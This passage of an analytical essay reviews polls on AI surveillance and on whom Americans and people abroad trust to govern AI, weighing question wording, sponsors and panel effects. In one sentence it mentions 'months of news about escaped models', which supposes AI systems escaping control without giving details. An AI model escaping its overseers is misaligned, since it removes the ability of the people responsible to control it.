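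Support for AI surveillance is higher when the question describes it in milder terms. In ITIF's poll, 54 per cent called AI-powered "mass surveillance" too dangerous and 30 per cent called it necessary. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, found 45 per cent in favour of the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" and 44 per cent against. Pollsters who describe the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute also have to choose whose description to use. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, accuses Amodei of exploiting the language of mass surveillance, on the grounds that the government already regarded mass surveillance of Americans as illegal.

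Sponsors also choose the questions. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, commissioned a survey of 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. Rocco (2026) reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 75 per cent wanted decisions about lethal force to involve "meaningful human judgment". The Pentagon also says humans make its final decisions, so this result does not favour either side.

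Online pollsters buy access to panels of volunteers, and the same question can produce different answers from different panels. EMI-RS (2026), a survey company, asked whether people supported AI firms working with the government on defence. Overall, 31 per cent did, but support ranged from 22 to 42 per cent depending on which supplier had recruited the respondents. The usual margin of error, about 3 points for a sample of 1,000, does not account for differences between suppliers.

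Even with these caveats, the polls indicate that more Americans wanted AI companies to be able to refuse some military uses than wanted the military to have unlimited access. The polls do not show that the public wanted Anthropic's leaders to decide alone.

### Whom Americans trust with AI in general

Anthropic paid for the largest recent survey on this question. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it had little reason to invent such an embarrassing result. The sample size reduces random error to 0.6 points, but it can't correct for any differences between the panel and the country's population.

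Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, reports on a survey in which Americans could pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. ITIF had asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI.

| Institution | Anthropic: trusted to decide on AI | Navigator: among the three most trusted to regulate it | ITIF: most trusted on AI decisions |
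|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts or review board | 43% | 48% | 22% |
| Federal government | 20% | 33% (a new AI agency) | 14% (the military) |
| International bodies | 20% | 21% | not reported |
| AI companies | 15% | 21% | 14% |

Independent experts come first in all three polls, but the label favours them, because "independent" is already a compliment and respondents can imagine whichever experts they like. Somebody appoints and pays the members of a real panel, and the panel can split, as the biosecurity board did over the bird flu papers. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis*, which tracks opinion on institutions generally, also finds that people trust science and academia more than business or government. The polls' ranking may therefore reflect existing trust in institutions more than any judgement about AI.

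Below the experts, the ranking depends on the task. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of people who say an institution cannot be trusted to *use* AI responsibly from the share who say it can. The federal government scored −28, large technology companies −18, AI companies −14, and schools and universities −3. This puts government below AI companies, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Someone might reasonably want officials to write the rules for AI but not want them to use it.

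Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Only 5 per cent believed they did, 47 per cent believed they did not, and 46 per cent said they did not know enough to say. When pollsters leave out that last option, many uncertain respondents give an opinion instead. People who said they knew more about AI did not trust its leaders more. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 64 per cent thought AI's leaders did not represent them, compared with 29 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

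By late September, after months of news about escaped models, 74 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Other countries

An international survey series led by Nicole Gillespie with the accounting firm KPMG comes closest to covering the full list of candidates. In the 2023 edition, people in 17 countries had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI in the public interest, and the least in governments and companies. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) extended the series to 47 countries and found broad demand for international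 rules. That demand does not imply trust in an international body to hold the technology, which only about a fifth of Americans seem to have.

Other large surveys compare only governments. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32 per cent did not. Trust reached 89 per cent in India. Median trust in outside powers to regulate AI effectively was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

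Trust in a country to regulate AI depends partly on people's politics. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 per cent on the left. Neither group is likely to have known more about American regulators, so both were probably judging the American government as a whole.

Results also depend on which countries are surveyed. Pew's next survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In several of them, including Pakistan, Malaysia and Bangladesh, people trusted China more than the United States or the EU (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). In June, the polling company Public First published a survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most respondents now thought China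 led the United States in AI capability, but that China still trailed on trust. Respondents evidently distinguished ability from good intentions, as Mayer and colleagues did.

An international custodian would need the two leading AI powers to accept it. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with other actors, such as international organisations, in between. Because neither public's first choice is acceptable to the other, an international body has a chance as the second choice of both.

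### What AI experts answer

Experts and the public disagree widely about AI's effects on jobs, the economy and health care, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They disagree less about whom to trust. Between August and October 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts identified through AI conferences. It found that 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. For confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the figures were 59 and 55 per cent.

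About 60 per cent of the experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Company staff may know about safeguards that outsiders cannot see, or they may be biased in favour of their employers. The survey predates the models and incidents of 2026.

### Consent and competence

A poll can show whether people accept an arrangement and what they would give up for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". How much progress to give up for safety is partly a question of values, and engineers have no special authority to answer it.

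Surveys can't settle whether a company can protect its model weights from theft, because that is a question of fact. Members of the public also have far less information than METR's evaluators, who saw Anthropic's internal evidence and still weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Polls are weak evidence even of consent when respondents have barely heard of the issue, and an American majority cannot consent on behalf of a hospital in Kenya. Elections and legislation give firmer consent because they bind people, but they offer voters few choices about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. In it, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent preferred the Republicans.

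### When people distrust every candidate

*Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies to manage it responsibly. Most respondents did not necessarily distrust both, since the share who did could be anywhere from 26 per cent (67 + 59 − 100) to 59 per cent. When Navigator offered a longer list of institutions, only 17 per cent trusted none of them.

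"The government" may also be too broad a category. In OECD (2026) data from 33 countries, 40 per cent of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43 per cent have low or no trust. People tend to trust the courts, police and civil service significantly more. A regulator that people see as part of the civil service might therefore start with more trust than one that visibly answers to a president.

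If people distrust every candidate, that is a good reason to divide control among them. People who distrust both a company and a ministry might accept an arrangement in which the company holds the model, the ministry must approve certain uses, and an auditor can publish objections. Most pollsters ask about one institution at a time, so they cannot detect support for such a combination. Change Research came closest by offering a compromise between company and military, which 23 per cent chose.

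Others would prefer that nobody had the capability. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October poll in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 per cent wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

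The US government would still have to enforce a halt on American companies, and Pew found that 67 per cent of Americans did not trust it to regulate AI well. In March, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. If both shares held at the same time, at least 41 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation from a government they did not trust to regulate well.
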